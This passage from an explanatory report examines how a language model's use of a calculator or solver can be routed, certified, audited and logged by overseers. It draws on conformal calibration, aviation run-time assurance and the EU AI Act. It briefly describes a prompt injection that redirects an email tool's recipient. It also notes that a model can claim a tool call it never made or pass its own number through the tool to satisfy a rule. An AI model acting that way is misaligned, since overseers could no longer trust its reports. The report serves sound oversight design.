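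Their system had three models, ordered from least to most expensive, and passed a pair to the next model when the current one's confidence was too low. They gave each model a third of the accepted 10% risk of a bad threshold and calibrated it only on pairs that the earlier models had passed on. This kept the chance that any of the three thresholds was bad to at most 10%. A company that tries two language models before calling a solver could divide its 5% between them in the same way.

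### Average, group and single-problem guarantees

Two certificates with the same percentage can limit different error rates. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of *all* cases that a medical system both accepts and gets wrong. By that measure the company's selective router scores 1%, since 100 of its 10,000 problems are kept and wrong. Among kept problems the error rate is 1.22%. The two rates can differ far more when a router keeps few problems. A router that kept only 1% of problems and got them all wrong would still score 1% on the first measure. Someone who receives an unaided answer needs to know the error rate among kept problems.

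Even that rate is an average, which can hide a group with a high error rate. If the company keeps 8,000 problems and gets 40 wrong, the rate is 0.5%. But if 400 of those problems are determinants and all 40 errors are among them, the company gets one determinant in ten wrong.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found this problem in controllers that decide which fields to allow in an agent's tool calls. A call to an email tool, for example, has fields for the recipient and the message. Text from a web page may properly influence the message, but an attacker could hide an instruction in the page that changes the recipient. Fields that set a target, such as a recipient or a payment account, made up about 12% of the total. A controller that limits harmful changes to 1% of all fields could therefore allow them in about 8% of target fields (1%/0.12). In one benchmark,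 a controller with an overall limit of 10% allowed harmful changes in only 2.9% of all fields, yet it allowed every target field that an attacker had changed.

Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of field, which requires enough examples of each. With n examples, the lowest error rate they can certify is 1/(n + 1). They had 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough to certify a limit of 1%. But they had at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials, so they couldn't certify a rate below 4% for these and had to pool them with other high-risk fields. The guarantee limits only the average error rate over possible calibration sets. Certifying 1% in this sense takes 99 examples without an error, compared with 299 to certify it with 95% confidence.

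The strongest guarantee covers each problem separately. In *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing*, Zeng and Jing (2025) define it for a fast model and an expert. In the company's terms, with a limit of 5%, it requires that for almost every problem x, the chance that the router keeps x *and* the model fails on x is at most 5%, where the chance is over the random calibration set used to build the router. They prove that a router meets this requirement if and only if, for almost every problem the model fails, the chance of keeping it is at most 5%.

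The theorem nearly restates the definition. If the model solves x, "keeps x and fails on x" can't happen, so the requirement holds. If the model fails on x, "keeps x and fails on x" is the same event as "keeps x".

A router that kept exactly the 9,000 problems the company's model solves would satisfy the definition and save 9,000 calls. The theorem therefore doesn't imply Zeng and Jing's conclusion that such a guarantee allows no savings, or Huang and colleagues' interpretation that the router must use the expert on almost every problem. The guarantee does require the router to recognise almost every failure, including those that look like easy successes. This is a formal version of the circularity argument, and a calibration set can't answer it because it contains evidence only about other problems.

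Checking the answer can guarantee a maximum error rate on each individual problem, which calibration can't. In the multiplication example, dividing by a random four-digit prime misses a wrong product at most 0.75% of the time, whichever numbers the user wants to multiply. So a router that lets the model multiply, applies this check and calls the calculator if the answer fails has this guarantee without a calibration set.

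Where no such check exists, Zeng and Jing propose guarantees for groups chosen in advance, such as subject areas or types of calculation. Their method works as follows:

1. For each group, find the loosest threshold at which the observed share of problems that are both kept and wrong, plus a safety margin, is within the limit.
2. If a problem belongs to several groups, apply the strictest of their thresholds.
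3. If it belongs to none, send it to the expert.

With high probability, the limit then holds simultaneously in every group that makes up at least a share g of all problems. The safety margin is roughly proportional to 1/√(ng), where n is the size of the calibration set. Halving the margin takes about four times as much data. For the same margin, covering groups that make up 1% of problems takes about ten times as much data as covering groups that make up 10%. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so a builder can't use it to calculate an exact sample size.

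To certify an error rate of at most 1% among kept problems in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence that all ten certificates are true, the company can allow each certificate a 0.5% risk of being false. By the zero-error bound, it then needs 528 kept problems without an error from each group, or 5,280 in total. If one group makes up only 1% of kept problems, a random sample would need about 52,800 kept problems to include 528 from that group, so the company should sample each group separately.

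Huang and colleagues tested group thresholds on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems sorted by subject. With a tolerance of 5%, a single threshold for all subjects let the loss exceed the limit in at least one subject, while separate thresholds kept it within the limit in all of them. Without labels, they form groups from the router's own scores, which can save computation but doesn't guarantee that the loss stays within the limit for any particular subject.

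### When the problems or the model change

All these bounds assume that future problems come from the same source as the calibration set. If the company's customers start sending harder problems, and the model fails 20% of them instead of 10%, the unchanged selective router may still keep 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 10,000 problems, it would then keep 7,200 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and the error rate among kept problems would rise from 1.22% to 2.7%.

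Replacing the model also voids the certificate, even if the new model is better. In the earlier upgrade example, the old router missed 250 of the new model's failures, so the error rate among the 8,200 problems it kept would rise to 3.0%. A certificate therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt, score and threshold.

Small changes from the calibration data can be harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one set of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, and still met every target in more than 90% of runs. Larger changes caused failures when Kotte calibrated thresholds on one set of tasks and applied them to another. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new tasks, and 14 of the 16 tests exceeded the 10% error target.

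Adjusting the threshold after each outcome did not help at any of the seven step sizes Kotte tried, except when the change was gradual. When Kotte split the data in its original order to imitate slow drift, the error rate exceeded the target in 15 of 25 cases with a fixed threshold and in 1 of 25 with an adjusted one.

A monitor that had access to the outcome of every problem, including those it held back, did not exceed the target in any of the 16 tests. It released an answer only when the evidence supported the target. Kotte proves that no monitor can guarantee staying within the target under arbitrary changes if it receives outcomes only for the answers it releases. Before its first release, such a monitor has no evidence about the new problems, so it can't distinguish a stream that the model answers well from one it answers badly.

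*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a similar success with a medical model that its developers kept updating during the test. In 20 runs at each of three error limits, the monitor never exceeded the limit. At limits of 20% and 25%, which were below the model's overall failure rate, the monitor released nothing. Five other methods exceeded those two limits in every run.

A company with a verified tool is well placed to get the outcomes that these monitors need, though it has to pay for the extra calls. It has three main ways to repair or protect a certificate:

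- *Certify groups separately.* If at most 1% of kept problems are wrong in every group, the same is true of any mixture of the groups. The certificate then survives a change in the mix, but not a change within a group.
- *Reweight the calibration set.* If the company knows that determinants have become twice as common, it can count them more heavily. Uddin and colleagues warn that estimating such weights adds uncertainty of its own.
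- *Sample each batch.* The company collects a batch of kept answers, picks some at random, checks them with the tool, and releases the batch only if the sample passes.

Sampling each batch gives the most protection, because it doesn't assume that new problems resemble old ones. The sample comes from the answers the company is about to release, so the bound holds even if the model has changed or an attacker chose the problems, as long as nobody can predict which answers the company will check. With the threshold that leaves 0.35% of kept problems wrong, checking 1,049 of the roughly 6,440 kept answers would allow the company to release about 83% of batches with a certificate of 1%. For the other batches, the company would have to check a larger sample or have the tool answer every problem. The method adds about 1,050 calls per batch and delays every answer until the check is done, so it can't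 be used for a chatbot that has to reply in seconds.

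## What oversight could require of routing

An *overseer* is anyone who sets conditions on a router but doesn't build it, such as a regulator, a large customer or a company's own safety team. The table lists six requirements an overseer could impose, starting with the one that gives the model the least choice about when to answer without a tool. The costs in the table are for the company with 10,000 problems.

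| Requirement | What it guarantees | Cost | Who can verify it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always call the tool for named classes of problem | The model never answers those problems unaided | One call per problem in the class | Anyone with a complete log | Someone has to decide what belongs to the class |
| Let a separate component decide | The model can't overrule the router | About 1,800 calls, plus building the router | An inspector with access to the software | The component misjudges a problem |
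| Check every kept answer where a cheap check exists | A wrong answer gets through only with a known, tiny probability | Up to 8,200 quick checks and about 100 extra calls | Anyone who repeats the check | Many problems have no cheap check |
| Certify an error rate per class | A limit on the average error rate in each class | At least 299 marked answers per class for a 1% limit | Someone who can re-mark the calibration set | The model or the problems change |
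| Audit a random sample | An estimate of the error rate after the fact | 164 calls for a 2% sample | An overseer with a copy of the tool | Rare errors escape the sample |
| Keep logs of calls | A record, with no promise about accuracy | Storage | Whoever runs the logging software | The log omits what matters |

This order is not a ranking by accuracy. If misstatements are spread evenly, always calling the tool produces 200 wrong answers and the selective router produces 136.

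### Drawing the boundary of a class

A short program that counts the digits in a question can't fully enforce the rule "send every product of numbers longer than four digits to the calculator". The question "How many seconds are there in 30 years?" contains only a two-digit number, but answering it takes 30 × 365 × 24 × 3,600 = 946,080,000, ignoring leap days. Recognising that the rule applies requires working out which calculation the question needs, and that is already part of formulation. Deciding whether a question belongs to a class such as "safety-critical calculations" takes even more judgement.

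If recognising the class takes judgement, whatever recognises it is also a router and can make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the company's problems belong to the class and a classifier misses 5% of them. The model then answers those 50 unaided and gets about 5 wrong at its usual failure rate. It may get more wrong, since the problems the classifier misses could also be harder for the model.

An overseer can avoid some of this judgement by defining the class by a problem's source, for example as every request entered in the dosage form of a hospital's software. The overseer could also require that everything go to the tool except a short list of exceptions. An unfamiliar problem then leads to a needless call instead of an unaided answer.

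A model can also obey the rule without benefiting from the tool. It might work out the number of seconds itself, ask the calculator for 946,080,000 × 1, and report the result. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes the general point that passing a claim through a tool does not by itself add support for it. A stricter rule would require every figure in the reply to come either from the user's request or from a logged calculation that starts with the user's figures.

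Reviewers who enforce such a rule have to check how the model reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right. The review rubric in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) counts it as an error to ignore a tool that directly solves the problem or to use a tool when the task requires none. If an agent was supposed to read files through a designated tool but wrote its own code to open them, the rubric treats that as a likely error even if the code works.

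### A separate component that decides

Named classes can't cover every problem, so an overseer may want a component outside the model to route the rest. An outside router prevents the model from failing to act on its own evidence that it needs the tool, but the router must differ enough from the model to make different mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety in autonomous systems, notes that running copies of the same software gives little protection against faults the copies share, and that such faults are common in systems that learn. A second copy of the same language model would therefore be a poor router.

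A separate component can also consider how much harm a mistake would do. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate between an agent and its tools. For each action the agent proposes, the gate estimates the probability of failure and the harm a failure would cause. It then lets the action run, verifies it first, tries it in an isolated copy of the system, or asks a person to approve it.

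In a simulation of tasks with 20 actions each, 14.75% of tasks included a seriously harmful error when a gate ranked actions by probability of failure alone. CASEL reduced this to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. A simpler gate that ranked actions by probability of failure multiplied by harm did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to people for approval, compared with 8.7% for CASEL.

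The researchers chose the effectiveness of each safeguard themselves, so the results compare the gates but don't predict how much harm they would prevent in real use. The paper calls CASEL "an allocation policy, not a safety guarantee". The design can also fail if its estimate of how much a mistake matters is wrong. When the researchers made the gate underestimate all harms by half, the rate of harmful tasks rose to 18.8%.

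### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers have long had to make a system safe when they can't verify its most capable part, which may be a human pilot or a complex autopilot. They use *run-time assurance*, in which a simpler system watches the capable one and steps in before it does something unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version called the Simplex architecture. It has a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor, and a switch that chooses which controller's commands to follow. In the classic design, engineers fully verify every part except the primary controller.

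A car approaching a wall shows how the monitor works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet but can't avoid crashing. The monitor therefore has to check whether the car can still stop. If the brakes reduce its speed by b metres per second every second, a car moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At a distance d from the wall, it can stop if

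v² ≤ 2bd.

With b = 8 and d = 50 metres, the highest safe speed is √800, or about 28 metres per second (100 kilometres per hour). Many times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It takes the command that the primary controller proposes and predicts the car's speed and position a moment later.
2. If the car could still stop from there, the command goes through.
3. If not, the switch applies the brakes instead.

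A car that can stop at the start will always be able to stop, because the switch lets through only commands that preserve this ability, and braking preserves it too. The argument depends on the brakes and the distance to the wall, not on how the primary controller drives. The monitor therefore doesn't need the primary controller's driving skill, and engineers can replace that controller without verifying the monitor again.

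The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it has a complex controller for highly optimised flight and a secondary controller, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

### The record of Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has protected American F-16 pilots since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path is about to come within a small buffer of the ground, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre.

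In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page has a date, so the counts may be from different times. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98% of these. The counts of saves are good evidence that the system works, but they leave out crashes it failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate.

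The designers' priorities were first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and then to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can switch the system off, and one predicted that a single false alarm would probably make them do so. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The designers concluded that a recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not be a nuisance.

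### Where the analogy breaks

An aircraft's height and speed are measurable, and physics predicts where it will be in two seconds, but no comparable measurement shows that a language model is approaching a wrong answer. A router that uses a probe or a confidence score relies on what happened with similar problems. Its error rate has to be measured again for every new model, so this approach loses one of the main advantages of Simplex.

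Auto GCAS gets its information from instruments and a map, regardless of what the pilot believes, whereas a solver usually gets its input from the language model that the overseer doesn't trust. Even a router that hands over every problem at the right moment can't prevent errors caused by the model misstating those problems. Aviation has a milder version of this weakness. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail if the real aircraft deviates significantly from the engineers' mathematical model of it.

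Checking the model's answers is much closer to Simplex than predicting its failures is. The remainder check for multiplication works for any model and needs no information about how the model found the product. Checking text is also easier than checking flight control in one respect, because a system can hold an answer until the check finishes, while an aircraft has to keep flying.

Such a check can replace verification of the backup. In Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues' *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), neither controller has to be verified in advance. The backup generates an escape path, and the monitor checks whether it is safe. If a new path fails, the aircraft can follow the last one that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave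 unsafe commands.

If every problem had a check that almost never missed an error, the company wouldn't need to predict failures. The model could answer all 10,000 problems, and the company would call the tool only for the 1,000 answers that failed the check. If misstatements were spread evenly, this would produce 9,980 right answers, as many as the perfect selector, with fewer calls than the selective router makes. But the check has to use the original problem, because an answer to a misstated problem can pass a check against the same misstatement.

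### Auditing a random sample

Where no quick check exists, an overseer can rerun a random sample of the kept problems through the tool. The selective router keeps 8,200 problems, and the model gets 100 of them (1.22%) wrong. In a 2% audit, each wrong answer has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so the audit has about an 87% chance of finding at least one error.

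| Wrong answers among the 8,200 | 2% audit (164 calls) | 5% audit (410 calls) | 20% audit (1,640 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 15% | 34% | 83% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 20% |

A small audit is likely to reveal a common fault but miss a rare one. If a single wrong answer could cause a disaster, an overseer needs a requirement that covers every answer.

Finding an error is also easier than measuring the error rate. A 2% audit would find two errors on average, but two errors in 164 answers are consistent with a true rate as high as 3.8% (at 95% confidence). Five errors in 410 answers are consistent with a rate of up to 2.5%. Neither result could show that the company meets a 1% limit, which would take the larger samples of a proper certificate.

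Random samples can also miss errors in small groups, such as the 40 wrong answers the model gives on 400 determinants. A 2% audit would include about 8 of these determinants and have a 57% chance of finding an error. Checking 50 would raise that chance to over 99%. An overseer should therefore take larger samples from classes where mistakes are likely or especially harmful.

Auditing takes much less work when a system defers to a verified tool than when it defers to people. If misstatements are spread evenly, the tool's result will differ from the model's on about 5 of the 164 answers in a 2% audit. About 2 of these will be the model's errors and 3 will be problems that were misstated to the tool. A person has to examine only those 5, which takes 50 minutes at ten minutes each. Without the tool, someone would have to work through all 164, which would take about 27 hours.

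Human experts also disagree and get tired, so a second opinion doesn't settle which answer was right. A language model can't always replace them. Ding and colleagues cite work on ChemCrow, a system that plans chemistry experiments, in which its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. A verified tool gives every auditor the same guarantee about the formal problem, and an overseer can run a separate copy.

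The savings depend on stating the problems correctly. If the company's model misreads a question when it answers unaided and then misreads it the same way for the tool, the two wrong answers will agree and the company will pass the audit. The overseer should therefore have a different model, or a person, state at least some of the sampled problems for the tool. The company also has to commit to its answers before the overseer chooses the sample. It can do this by sending the overseer a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole batch, which would no longer match if anyone changed an answer.

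### What a log can show

A useful routing log records every problem, the router's score and threshold, and the chosen route. For problems sent to the tool, it should also include the formal input, the tool's version and result, and the final reply. Overseers can't detect underuse from a log of tool calls alone, because it omits the problems the router didn't send to the tool.

The software around the model has to write this record, since a model can report a tool call it never made. *EPISTEME* (2026) shows how to combine the model's account with the software's for agents that run commands on a computer. The model must declare the type of action each command performs and give a reason for it. The software compares the files before and after the command, records what changed, and flags any conflict with the declaration. A router could similarly record the model's stated reason for answering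 without a tool alongside the measured outcome of an audit.

Even a complete log doesn't show why a model did something. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up one customer charge and then refunds another. The two charges might be for the same amount, and the refund might be correct, but the agent had no evidence about the charge it refunded. A log can expose this mismatch, but not which information the model relied on internally.

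### Whether needless calls are a fault

Most of these requirements would lead to more tool calls, and some researchers think agents already make too many. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an agent should call an external tool only when it can't complete the task reliably by its own reasoning. The agent estimates its chance of succeeding without the tool and calls the tool if the estimate is below a threshold α. They worry mainly that an agent that keeps handing over tasks it could do itself will not get better at them through experience.

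In their formal argument, they divide the effort a task requires into internal reasoning and external interaction. They define E* as the lowest total effort of any successful strategy, and conclude that tools move effort around without removing it. But the definition implies only that no successful strategy can use less than E*, and strategies can still exceed it by different amounts. A calculator call may take far less total effort than multiplying two 13-digit numbers in writing.

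The concern about learning is more serious, but it applies to a model that is still learning. A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't get better at arithmetic by doing a customer's sums. Its developer can have it practise without a calculator during training, when nobody depends on the answers, and still require one after deployment. Wang and colleagues say their position fits best when the main aims are efficient use of information and the development of intelligence. They also let α reflect tolerance for risk, so an overseer could set it at 99.9% and still follow their rule.

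An overseer has reasons to prefer that a model call tools too often rather than too rarely. A tool call leaves a formal input and a result that outsiders can check, while an unaided answer leaves at most the model's account of its reasoning. A needless call may also do little harm. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where false alarms interrupt a mission, with lift doors, where false alarms are much more acceptable than failing to detect a person. A quick, needless calculator call is more like a false alarm at the lift doors.

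But calling the tool more often can increase errors. For the company, always calling the tool produces 80 fewer errors than the selective router if all the misstatements fall on problems the model would fail anyway, but 64 more if the misstatements are spread evenly. An overseer should therefore find out how often calling the tool replaces a right answer with a wrong one before demanding more calls.

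Needless calls are also more dangerous when a tool can change something. A calculator only returns a number, but a tool that makes payments or deletes files can do lasting damage. Even harmless calls can make a system so slow that people stop using it. It makes sense to err toward overuse when a tool is fast, has no side effects and receives correctly stated problems.

### What current rules require

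The EU AI Act has detailed rules on accuracy, fallback and human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people for loans or jobs. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. Four parts of the Act matter most for routing:

- *Accuracy.* Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life. The provider has to state the level and how it was measured, but the Act sets no minimum figure.
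- *Fallback.* The same article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, without making them compulsory.
- *Human oversight.* Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design also has to help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.
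- *Logs.* Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

None of these provisions explicitly addresses routing. Suppose a bank uses a language model to work out how much of each applicant's income goes to debt payments. The Act would require the bank's supplier to state the system's accuracy, but would not require the model to use a calculator. The supplier could give one overall figure without separating unaided answers from those that used a tool. The logging duty covers events relevant to identifying risks, which a regulator might take to include routing decisions.

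Human oversight is a weak substitute here, because a loan officer can't tell from a percentage whether the model calculated it correctly. The officer would have a better chance if the screen showed which figures came from a calculator. The Act's rule that people must understand the system's limits could support a demand for such labels, though it doesn't explicitly require them.

Many uses of language models, including most general chatbots, fall outside the high-risk category, so these duties don't apply to them. In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework published by the standards agency NIST in 2023 recommends having ways to override or switch off a system that performs badly. It is voluntary and has no rule about when a model should hand a problem to a tool.

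The closest existing rules come from aviation. ASTM, a standards body, has published a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. It covers handing control from an unverified system to a safer one, but it applies to flying, not answering questions. An overseer who wants rules for routing today has to write them into a contract or an internal policy. For the company with 10,000 problems, the contract could require a log of every problem the model keeps, an audit of 5% of each batch using the overseer's own copy of the tool, and a new certificate whenever the model changes.
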